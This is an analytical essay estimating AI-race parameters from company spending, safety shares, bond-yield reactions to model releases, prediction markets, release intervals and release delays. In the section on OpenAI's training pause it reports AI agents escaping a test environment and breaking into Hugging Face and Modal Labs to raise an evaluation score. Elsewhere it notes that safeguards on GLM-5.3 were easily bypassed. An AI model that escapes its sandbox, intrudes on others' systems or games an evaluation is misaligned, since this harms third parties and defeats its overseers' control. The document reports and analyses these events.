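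Even if the $28.5 trillion estimate were accurate, it would mainly be useful as a loose upper limit on the prize. It measures revenue rather than profit and covers every seller in the market, and much of that revenue would also be open to a company that reached AGI second. The $2.79 trillion that OpenAI and Anthropic need in Peterson's reference case is 11% of SpaceX's AI market but 56% of Peterson's $5 trillion market, so someone who accepted SpaceX's estimate would find the two companies' valuations easy to justify. SpaceX was trying to sell shares when it published the estimate, which gave it a strong reason to choose a large figure.

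### What a researcher is worth

Developers bid for people as well as chips. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, disputed this and told employees that such sums had gone only to a few senior people and were not simply signing bonuses. Later that summer *The New York Times* reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, had turned down an offer from Meta of about $125 million over four years, then accepted one of about $250 million.

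Offers like these look like evidence that a small lead is very valuable. Gan's calibrated model allows a rough check. With three evenly matched developers and his value for decisiveness, arriving a month earlier raises a developer's chance of winning by 1.7 percentage points, or about 0.055 points per day. Paying $250 million for a researcher who brought arrival forward by one day would therefore make sense if the prize were worth at least $456 billion. If the researcher saved a week, the prize would need to be worth at least $65 billion.

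Hiring from a rival is worth more because it can also slow the rival down. If the hire speeds up one developer by a day and delays the other by a day, the minimum prize falls from $456 billion to $304 billion. All three figures depend on a decisiveness that Gan chose to fit his assumptions and on a guess about what one person can do.

The offers can also make sense without a race. Suppose a company spends $70 billion a year on computing. Paying a researcher $250 million over four years costs $62.5 million a year, about 0.09% of that spending. A researcher who made the computers 0.1% more productive would earn back the salary, even at a company with no competitors. High pay may reflect the cost of chips more than the value of being first.

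Pay also depends on bargaining, so an offer of $250 million implies only that Meta thought the researcher was worth at least that much. The expected cost may be lower than the headline figure if part of the package is shares or depends on performance. A few famous offers are also a poor guide to a company's average researcher.

Some hiring, like some computing, serves present customers. Peterson notes that Anthropic has committed $100 million to train 10,000 engineers who help customers use its models. Including them in a headcount would make the company's research effort look much larger than it is.

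### The share that goes to safety

If spending is evidence about the size of the prize, the share that developers spend on safety should be evidence about how much danger they see. Gan assumed that 5% of computing power goes to safety research. Published figures for the safety share are scarce and mostly several years old, and each is based on a different definition.

**Computing power.** In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then, over four years. Because that amount was fixed, it would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI added capacity. If capacity doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, the share would fall to 1.25% after two years. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never received the promised computing power.

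Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* in August 2024 that the number of people at OpenAI working on the long-term dangers of AGI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. That was less than 2% of the company's employees, who numbered well over 1,000 at the time. His count is one former employee's estimate and leaves out people who worked on the safety of current products.

**Papers.** The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, classified about 2% of AI research papers from 2017 to 2022 as safety research. Most of those papers came from universities and from companies outside the race, so the figure is a poor measure of how much safety research the racing developers do. Counting only a developer's own papers could overstate the share of its research that goes to safety, since it may publish safety findings freely while keeping its methods for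 building stronger models secret.

All three figures are low, but a low share does not show that a developer thinks the danger is small. Suppose a developer has a one-in-three chance of winning a $600 billion prize, so its expected winnings are $200 billion if there is no catastrophe. It puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and is considering moving another 1% of its computing power to safety. It expects this to remove a tenth of that risk and lower its chance of winning by half a percentage point.

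The risk would fall by two percentage points, which is worth $4 billion. The lower chance of winning costs half a percent of $600 billion, or $2.4 billion after allowing for the 20% risk that there is no prize to win. The developer therefore makes the move. Any of these changes would stop it:

| Reason for a low safety share | Value of moving 1% of computing to safety | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sees a 10% risk instead of 20% | $2 billion | $2.7 billion |
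| Safety work removes a twentieth of the risk instead of a tenth | $2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| The move lowers its chance of winning by a full point instead of half | $4 billion | $4.8 billion |

The developer in the first row is the only one that thinks the technology is less dangerous than before. The developer in the second row is as worried as before but doubts that more research would help. The one in the third believes the research would help but cannot accept the delay. A regulator would want to respond differently to each, because evidence about the danger might persuade the first developer, better research methods the second, and a limit on all competitors the third.

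A high share would also be ambiguous, because it depends on what counts as safety. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that safety research can help systems follow users' instructions, which also makes them better products. A company might do a lot of this work for commercial reasons alone. Anthropic's filing could be biased in the other direction, since Mowshowitz suspects the company plays down how much it would give up for safety in order to sound like a normal business.

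### What companies could report

Companies could settle some of these questions without revealing how their models work. Chan and colleagues propose measures for tracking the automation of AI research, and several would be useful here. They consider three relatively easy for a company to track: the number of researchers, how it divides its computing power among uses, and the share of its research spending that goes to capital such as chips instead of staff. Recording how researchers spend their time would take more work.

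The contest calculation's estimate of the prize spans a 200-fold range, partly because it is unknown whether a quarter of Anthropic's computing power or all of it goes toward the race. Reporting the split would narrow the range by a factor of four. Cunningham and colleagues count the division of research spending among the biggest unknowns.

The same reports could include safety's share of staff and computing, if companies agreed on a definition. Headcount will become less informative as AI does more of the research, because a small team with many AI systems may do more than a large one without them. Chan and colleagues warn that safety research could be harder to speed up with AI than capabilities research, because it is harder to tell whether a system has become safer. They suggest surveying staff on how much AI helps each kind of work. The answers would help distinguish the second row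 of the table, where safety research is unproductive, from the other two.

Some of these numbers are commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect them in confidence, perhaps publishing only industry totals. Totals would protect the companies but be much less useful for estimating a race model. An industry that uses 5% of its computing for safety could contain three developers at 5%, or one at 13% and two at 1%. In the second case, the three probably disagree about the danger, the prize or their chances of winning.

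## Financial market reactions to AI releases

Government bond prices can reflect beliefs about AI, even though a bond pays the same amount whichever developer wins the race. This is because the value of a future payment depends on how rich the bond's owner expects to be by then and whether they expect to be alive.

### Why abundance and doom should both raise interest rates

The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argued that people who expect AI to make everyone much richer have little reason to save, and people who expect it to kill everyone have none. When people save less, borrowers must offer more to attract money, so long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) rise. The standard formula is

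real interest rate = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg* − *γ*²*σ*²/2.

Here *ρ* is impatience, the extra return people want for waiting a year, and *δ* is the yearly chance of an event after which savings no longer matter. *g* is expected growth in consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The last term is negative because people save more as a precaution when they are unsure about future growth, which has standard deviation *σ*.

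With *ρ* at 0.5% and *γ* at 2, the formula gives:

| What savers believe | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| Growth of 1% a year, give or take 2 points | 2.4% |
| Growth of 3% instead of 1% | 6.4% |
| Growth of 1%, with a 4% yearly chance of extinction | 6.4% |
| Growth of 1%, with a 4% yearly chance of abundance so great that savings are irrelevant | 6.4% |
| Growth of 1%, give or take 10 points | 0.5% |

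A high rate could therefore reflect expectations of either abundance or extinction. A low rate is more informative, because it limits how likely investors can think either outcome is. The asset manager State Street puts the yield on ten-year Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), US government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, at about 1.9% in April 2026. If the other terms in the formula added up to zero, that yield would imply a chance of about 17% that extinction or abundance arrives within ten years, and if they added up to more than zero, the chance would be lower. Investors who put that chance at 75%, the risk in Gan's calibrated takeoff, would demand a yield about 14 percentage points higher than they otherwise would.

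In 2023 Chow and colleagues argued that low 30- to 50-year real interest rates meant either that transformative AI was decades away or that markets were badly wrong. Later that year, in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, they tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds from four countries and forecasters' inflation expectations for 89 countries. They found that higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates, though some other studies have found a weak or even negative relationship.

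The level of interest rates also has too many causes to be a good measure of beliefs about AI. The ten-year TIPS yield has risen by three percentage points during the AI boom, from about −1.1% in mid-2021. But governments have borrowed heavily over the same period, and so have technology companies, which raised $250 billion in debt between January and early June 2026, according to Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026).

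Stock prices are even harder to interpret. Chow and colleagues point out that faster growth raises future profits but also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them, while fear of extinction lowers share prices. In a paper he had AI generate, Chen (2026) adds that people may buy AI stocks as insurance against losing their livelihoods to AI. They would then pay more than the expected profits justify, and an analyst who ignored this would overestimate the prize.

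### Yields around thirty release dates

One way around these problems is to look only at how yields change when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) does this for major model releases. Its July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

Andrews and Farboodi's main window runs from 30 trading days before a release to 30 days after, about six weeks on each side. They also use a window of 15 days on each side. Both windows start before the release because some outsiders see models early. The evaluation group METR, for example, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. Sixteen of the 30 release dates fall in 2025, so many windows overlap, and Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to divide each day's change in yields among the releases around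 it.

Long-term bond yields fell around AI releases. The average decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, lasted for weeks and exceeded 10 basis points (a tenth of a percentage point) at some maturities. Yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell.

Thirty dates is a small sample, and bond markets react to much other news. Andrews and Farboodi therefore drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real ones, and counted how often these produced changes as extreme. After correcting for testing many bonds at once, they found that this happened about 4% of the time for the 15-day window and 13% for the 30-day one. A second test kept the real dates and shifted the yield data forward and backward by up to 199 trading days, which allows for developers timing releases in response to one another. The corresponding figures were 8% and 15%. The evidence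 that yields fell is fairly good over the three weeks on each side of a release and weak over six.

The study classified each release by how forecasts changed around it on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell mainly around the first group, where random dates matched the 15-day result less than 1% of the time. Yields did not clearly move around the second group.

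This fall in yields is the opposite of what the formula predicts for good news about growth. Taken literally, the formula implies that each release lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, if *γ* is 2, or lowered the yearly chance of extinction or abundance by 0.098 percentage points. More uncertainty would also lower yields, but its effect should compound over time and lower distant interest rates most. Andrews and Farboodi found almost no such pattern. They also ruled out a change in the chance of extinction or abundance as the whole explanation, because it would affect ordinary and inflation-protected bonds of the same maturity equally, and the relative prices of these bonds changed.

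The size of the effect is a reason to doubt it. Over 30 releases, the declines in the yearly chance of extinction or abundance would total 2.9 percentage points. Unless other news kept raising it again, investors must have put the yearly chance at 2.9% or more, or at least about 26% over a decade, before most of them had heard of ChatGPT.

The estimates have also changed with each version of the study:

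| Version | Releases analyzed | Method | Fall in the yearly chance of extinction or abundance, per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 15, from five developers | Mainly averages | 0.132 points |
| September 2025 | 15, from five developers | Mainly medians | 0.208 points |
| July 2026 | 30 dates, four developers | Regression | 0.098 points |

The first version, *Pricing Transformative AI*, covered 2023 and 2024 and included the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It suggested that new models might have made investors more pessimistic about AI's effects. Andrews said in MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* that he had expected any change to be toward higher growth expectations. The 2026 version adds the split between good and bad news and no longer favors the pessimistic reading. Andrews and Farboodi now say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

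### Faster growth could make government debt safer

Lustig, Kung and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, think yields fell because investors became more optimistic. Taxes pay for government debt, and economic growth raises tax revenue more than it raises spending. They cite official US projections that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. Faster growth would do the reverse, making the debt easier to repay, so investors would accept a lower yield.

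According to one essay's calculation, an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt, now about $32 trillion, after allowing for the higher real interest rates that growth should bring. If markets fully priced this in, yields would fall by about 70 basis points, though the essay gives the figure as 101 elsewhere.

The 2025 study measured a fall of 9 basis points over fifteen days around releases. If a fall of 70 basis points corresponds to a 0.1-point rise in expected growth, investors would have raised their growth forecasts by about 0.013 points per release. In Andrews and Farboodi's model, a similar fall implies that investors cut their forecasts by 0.049 points, so even the direction of the change in beliefs depends on the model.

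Andrews and Farboodi tested the fiscal explanation with credit default swaps, which insure investors against a government default. If releases made US debt safer, this insurance should have become cheaper, but its price changes around releases were mostly similar to those around random dates. The gap between corporate and government yields should also have widened around good news, but it didn't. Neither test is decisive. The swaps don't cover inflation, which can erode a government's debts without a default. But inflation cannot be the whole explanation, because yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell.

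*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) estimates the real short-term rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead, excluding the extra return they demand for holding long-term bonds. This rate has risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but it fell by a total of 23 to 35 basis points in three-day windows around AI releases. Lustig, Kung and Paron find that ordinary ten-year yields fell by 6.6 basis points per release in windows of the same length, or more than one percentage point over 17 releases. The two studies use different dates, but the gap between their results suggests that much of the fall in yields came from lower expected inflation or a smaller risk premium. Beliefs about growth and extinction should mainly affect the expected real rate, which fell much less.

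Andrews and Farboodi discuss two ways the distribution of gains from AI could also lower yields. If AI enriches shareholders and threatens wages, the people who rely on safe bonds may expect to be poorer even though the economy grows. Or the gains may go to wealthy households, who save most of them and bid up bond prices. PIMCO, a large bond investor, accepts part of the optimistic account. It has written that AI may lower interest rates for some years, through precautionary saving and better public finances, even if it raises long-run growth.

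### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in these studies are closed, meaning the developer keeps the trained model private and sells access. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) adds open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and covers 24 closed and 23 open releases. Long-term yields fell by roughly 10 basis points around the closed releases and rose by about the same amount around the open ones. Across all 47 releases together, the effect was close to zero.

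Open and closed models use similar technology, so it is hard to see why one kind would lower growth expectations and the other raise them. Björkegren suggests that investors may be reacting to who will profit from AI, or to how it will spread. In Tan's preemption model, a good open-weight model would raise the share of the value that goes to those who come second, which shrinks the prize. Yields would be more useful for estimating race models if they responded to that share than if they responded only to growth. But the rise in yields around open releases is sometimes hard to distinguish from their general trend. Björkegren also finds no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later. Andrews and Farboodi's main 2026 result depends on that distinction.

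### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Two open-weight models from China had a more visible effect on share prices. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3*, compares the days when markets reacted to each:

| | DeepSeek R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
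| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| OpenAI (futures) | – | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | – | −1.8% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | – | −35.1% |

The US stock market fell by the same amount after the DeepSeek and Kimi K3 releases, but different companies fell most. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input, against $15 for OpenAI's o1-preview, and reported very low training costs. Investors concluded that developers would need fewer chips, so the chipmaker Nvidia fell most. Moonshot priced Kimi K3 much closer to its leading American rivals, and the largest losses were at Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers with similar products and no other large business.

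In a race model, R1 was news about the cost of effort, and K3 was news about the number of serious competitors. Suppose a new competitor reduces every other developer's chance of winning by the same percentage. If investors raise the newcomer's chance from zero to 5%, each other developer's chance falls by 5% of its previous value, and so does the part of its value that depends on winning. The 5% fall in OpenAI's futures would then mean that investors gave Moonshot a 5% chance if OpenAI's whole value depended on winning, or 10% if half of it did. Under the same two assumptions, Anthropic's fall implies a chance of 1.8% or 3.6%, although it was in the same race.

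These figures are too rough to use as estimates. Neither company had yet sold shares to the public, so the futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, where trading may be thin. Anthropic's futures fell only slightly more than the whole market. Companies were reporting earnings during both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also reassessing chip stocks and watching renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. For these reasons, Taboga treats the comparison as descriptive.

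Investors may also have been wrong to conclude from R1 that cheaper AI would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the spring of 2025 to $82 billion a year later, as cheaper AI led people to use more of it.

### Betting on the best model

Prediction markets seem to offer a direct measure of win probability. On Polymarket, for example, traders have bet on which company will have the best AI model at the end of a given month. A share bet on a company pays $1 if its model has the highest score on the Arena leaderboard on the closing date, and nothing otherwise. A price of 40 cents therefore corresponds to a chance of about 40%.

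Arena ranks models by asking people to compare two answers without knowing which model wrote them. The ranking measures which released model people prefer, and a developer may be keeping a stronger one for its own research. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI each held first place at some point between May 2023 and August 2025, according to the leaderboard records Andrews and Farboodi used to choose which developers to study.

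When a contract has only a month to run, its price depends mostly on which developer is ahead now and which is about to release a model. Suppose one of two developers is a month ahead and neither has a release planned. Its shares might trade at 95 cents, even though Gan's contest formula, with his calibrated decisiveness, gives it only a 52% chance of winning the race. A developer due to release a far better model next month could trade at 5 cents and still be the favorite to reach AGI.

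A contract on who reaches AGI first would have the right horizon, but nobody could collect on it after an extinction. Suppose two developers are equally likely to win, and a win by the careless one causes extinction half the time, while a win by the careful one never does. The careless developer then wins without extinction in 25% of cases, and the careful one in 50%. Because traders care only about cases in which they get paid, they would price the careless developer at 33 cents, even though its chance of winning is 50%. If abundance would make money worthless, the price would also exclude those outcomes.

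### Whether developers share investors' beliefs

Bond investors and AI developers appear to have different expectations about economic growth. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest US technology companies spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025 and were expected to spend about twice that in 2026. These companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. According to Andrews and Farboodi, Wachter and Wachter infer that the companies expect high economic growth, though with much uncertainty. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin discusses why interest rates do not yet reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

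With the values used earlier, growth of 10% a year would imply a real interest rate of about 20%. A developer whose leaders expected such growth would think market interest rates were far too low, and would have good reason to borrow and build. Heavy borrowing at low rates could mean that developers are more optimistic than their lenders, or that they have ordinary plans to serve more customers.

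Investors' beliefs still affect the race because developers need their money, but using those beliefs in place of the developers' own could badly distort an estimate. Suppose that impatience and ordinary growth explain 0.7 percentage points of the 1.9% yield on ten-year TIPS, and fear of extinction explains the rest. The implied risk of extinction is about 11% over ten years, just under the 11.8% minimum in Gan's calibration. An analyst who used the investors' figure would therefore find no value of decisiveness that fits, however strongly the developers felt the pressure to be first.

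## Release dates, delays and capability gaps

Developers decide when to train, test and sell a model, so timing is more direct evidence of their beliefs than bond yields are. It can help estimate three of the quantities in race models. The time between two developers reaching the same test score measures the capability gap between them. The time from finishing a model to selling it is part of the cost of safety. A developer that holds back a finished model gives up revenue, so a long delay may be evidence of perceived catastrophe risk.

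### Intervals between releases

Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Release notes* and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The rest come from AI News Today (for GPT-5.5), Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*, and two Releasebot trackers that copy the developers' announcements, *Claude Developer Platform Updates & Release Notes* and *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

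| Series | Model | Release | Time since previous model in series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus | Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | – |
| | Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 111 days |
| | Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | 73 days |
| | Opus 4.7 | April 16, 2026 | 70 days |
| | Opus 4.8 | May 28, 2026 | 42 days |
| | Opus 5 | July 24, 2026 | 57 days |
| | Opus 5.5 | September 22, 2026 | 60 days |
| Anthropic, Fable | Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | – |
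| | Fable 5.1 | September 1, 2026 | 84 days |
| | Fable 5.2 | November 9, 2026 | 69 days |
| OpenAI, flagship | GPT-5.3-Codex | February 5, 2026 | – |
| | GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | 28 days |
| | GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | 49 days |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9, 2026 | 77 days |
| | GPT-6 Astra | Late summer 2026 | Nearly two months |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 18, 2026 | About two and a half months |

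Anthropic's Opus releases were 111 days apart in late 2025 and about 60 days apart by the summer of 2026. OpenAI's intervals grew from 28 days to 77 in the first half of 2026. A year earlier, it had released o3-mini, GPT-4.5 and o3 within 75 days. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to the public on October 13, about eight months after Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

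The intervals between releases depend on which models are counted together. If Opus and Fable are treated as one series, Anthropic released a model every five weeks on average between April 16 and November 9. Some releases lowered costs more than they improved capabilities. Anthropic described Opus 5.5 as equal to Fable 5.1 on most work and 40% cheaper to run than Opus 5. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29 as a cheaper alternative to GPT-6 Astra, and it scored one point lower than Astra on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

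A simple model shows why shorter intervals between releases have several possible explanations. Suppose a developer spends *F* dollars on testing and launching each release. Research improves its best internal model by *ρ* index points a month, and the developer loses *a* dollars of business a month for every point by which the model on sale falls short of the internal one.

1. If the developer releases a model every *T* months, the shortfall grows from zero to *ρT* between releases and averages *ρT*/2.
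2. The monthly cost is therefore *F*/*T* + *aρT*/2.
3. This cost is lowest when *T* = √(2*F*/(*aρ*)), and each release is then *ρT* points better than the last.

Starting from a two-month interval, three different changes would halve it:

| Assumptions | Interval | Improvement per release |
|---|---|---|
| *F* = $200 million, *a* = $25 million, *ρ* = 4 | 2 months | 8 points |
| Research is four times as fast | 1 month | 16 points |
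| Competition makes each missing point four times as costly | 1 month | 4 points |
| Testing and launch cost a quarter as much | 1 month | 4 points |

The size of each improvement can therefore distinguish faster research from stronger competition and cheaper testing, but it cannot separate the last two, which a regulator would want to do.

The few available scores are more consistent with faster research than with smaller steps. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5.5 was about 8 points better than GPT-5, a gain that took OpenAI about eight months and five numbered versions. Fable 5.2 scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), which is 8 points above Fable 5.1's score from 69 days earlier. But this comparison rests on a handful of scores from two companies, and Anthropic had already reached 169 with Opus 5.5 between the two Fable models.

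### How far behind the followers are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on an index of many tests and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

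Kimi's gap had been only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. It then grew by one day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. A gap measured just before a follower's next release can be much longer than one measured just after it, even if neither developer has sped up or slowed down.

Raschka's figure also measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, which may differ from how long the follower needs to catch up. Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368, 31 points above Kimi. Anthropic gained about 31 points in the 69 days between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, but no more than about 14 in the 84 days before that. Moonshot would need a little over two months to reach 368 at the faster pace, and at least six months at the slower one.

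The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares models on a version of Epoch's index made up of cybersecurity tests. The top open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scores 160, which places it between GPT-5.4 (157, from March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April). The UK government's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months for two earlier open-weight models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

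Other measures of general ability put the gap at roughly four months. Epoch AI's average since January 2026 is four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from the length of tasks models can complete. An earlier comparison on 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The private figure may be more accurate, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

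The leading closed developers are much closer together. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 169. Gemini 4 Argon, which matched Fable 5.1's score of 166, came out six weeks after Anthropic released Fable, or four weeks if the gap is measured to the date Google gave Argon to its partners.

### From months to odds

In Gan's contest model, a lead of *L* months multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by exp(*κL*). His *κ* of 0.075 per month rests on assumed figures, so the table also gives results for a race twice as decisive. The percentages are the leader's chance of beating a single rival.

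| Lead | *κ* = 0.075 | *κ* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Raschka) | × 1.25 (56%) | × 1.57 (61%) |
| 4 months (Epoch AI's average) | × 1.35 (57%) | × 1.82 (65%) |
| 6.5 months (cybersecurity) | × 1.63 (62%) | × 2.65 (73%) |
| 9 months (private benchmarks) | × 1.96 (66%) | × 3.86 (79%) |

Doubling the decisiveness *κ* has the same effect as doubling the lead, so knowing the lead precisely would not help much without a better estimate of *κ*.

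Gan's formula applies to the dates when developers finish the takeoff. A three-month gap between the models on sale today produces these odds only if the developers also finish the takeoff three months apart. The gap could widen if the leader's better model speeds up the leader's research, or close if the follower copies the leader's work. The odds are also for winning the commercial prize, and a developer that finishes second can still win it if customers switch to its later model.

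### Models that outsiders cannot see

Raschka points out that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models. The delay is partly documented for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's partners had been using the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026, and the public could not buy a model of that class until Fable 5 came out on June 9. Anthropic was therefore more than two months ahead of its public products. Within a week of releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

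A developer knows about its own private models but may see only its rivals' public ones. Suppose two equally advanced developers each keep their best model private for two months. If each compares its private model with the other's public one, each believes it is two months ahead. At *κ* = 0.15, both put their chance of winning at 57%. If each instead suspects the other of holding models back for four months, both put it at 43%. An outsider who compared their public models would see a tie in both cases and could not tell whether the developers thought they were ahead or behind.

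### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven partner organizations and more than 40 others that maintain critical software, and withheld it from everyone else. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted software makers to fix such flaws before attackers had a similar model. Before selling models this capable to the public, it also wanted to develop safeguards that block dangerous requests.

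A delay like this implies a minimum only for the value of avoiding a harm multiplied by the developer's estimate of how much waiting reduced its probability. Suppose that selling the model widely would have added 10% to Anthropic's revenue, which was running at $47 billion a year by May. Waiting until June 9 then cost about $800 million. If Anthropic thought that waiting lowered the chance of a disastrous cyberattack by one percentage point, avoiding the attack must have been worth at least $80 billion to it. If it thought the chance fell by ten points, the minimum is $8 billion.

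The calculation fails if Anthropic lacked the chips to serve the model to everyone, because it then gave up little revenue by waiting. Mythos Preview may well have been expensive to run. After an initial $100 million in free credits, Anthropic priced it at $25 per million input tokens, compared with $10 for Fable 5. In September, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the company released Fable 5.1 to all customers but Mythos 5.1 only to participants in Project Glasswing, and charged the same price for both. A chip shortage cannot easily explain that difference in access. Anthropic had introduced Fable 5 as a Mythos-class model that it had made safe for general use, so the restriction seems to have depended on the safeguards.

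Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell advertises how good it is, and the free credits introduced it to some of the largest technology companies. Still, some outsiders accepted the stated reasons. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, thought the industry needed the time to prepare.

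Fear of liability would have produced much the same delay as concern for the victims of an attack. One way to tell these motives apart is to look for spending to prevent harms that nobody could blame on the company. Anthropic's $4 million donation to open-source security organizations is some evidence of wider concern, but the amount is tiny compared with its revenue.

Even a sincere delay would show concern about criminals misusing the model. A developer can have that concern and still think AI is very unlikely to escape human control, so the delay cannot be used to estimate the probability of catastrophe in Gan's model.

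It also depends on how far ahead Anthropic thought it was. Holding a model back protects people only until someone else releases an equally dangerous one. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that this had effectively happened. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Zhipu's model could also build complete attacks without human help, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in criticizing a rival's safeguards. GLM-5.3 also still scores five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's index.

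The restriction had given defenders about five months, in which they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. A developer that expected a head start of only a month would have had much less reason to wait, even if it feared cyberattacks just as much.

### OpenAI's training pause

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman said the incident forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The later Axios article describes a pause in parts of frontier development. Neither gives the length of the pause.

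Pausing training may be stronger evidence of concern than withholding a finished model, because it delays the research itself. In Gan's model, if one of three evenly matched developers stopped all research for two weeks, its chance of winning would fall by about 0.8 percentage points. With a prize of $450 billion, that is an expected loss of about $3.5 billion, though a partial pause would cost less.

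The incident also resembled the catastrophe in the race models more closely than criminal misuse does, because the agents did something OpenAI had not intended. But OpenAI had reason to stop even if it was not worried about catastrophe. Its software was breaking into other companies' computers, and it needed to find the cause before that happened again, if only to avoid claims for damages.

A chip shortage is an unlikely explanation for OpenAI's pause, because pausing leaves expensive chips idle unless the company can quickly find other work for them. Publicity might explain why Altman talked about the pause, since he was also discussing a slower pace of development with the White House, but not why OpenAI would stop work. The accounts mention no government order.

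The release dates do not show the pause. GPT-6 Astra came out less than two months after GPT-5.6, which came out 77 days after GPT-5.5. An analyst with only the dates would conclude that OpenAI had sped up. How OpenAI released Astra is better evidence of a change. Thurrott reports that the model had additional safeguards and went first to selected organizations.

### Delays at the government's request

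GPT-5.6 also began with a limited release, about two months after GPT-5.5, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI upgrading ChatGPT and Codex with new GPT-5.6 models in limited release*. OpenAI began offering it to paying ChatGPT users on July 9. An October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, attributes the limited release to a US government request.

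OpenAI had reason to take such a request seriously. On June 12 the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after Fable 5 went on sale. Anthropic restored access on July 1. OpenAI's agreement therefore implies only that it expected refusing to be worse for it than waiting. The delay is evidence of the government's concerns, and OpenAI might have released the model to everyone at once if the government had not made the request.

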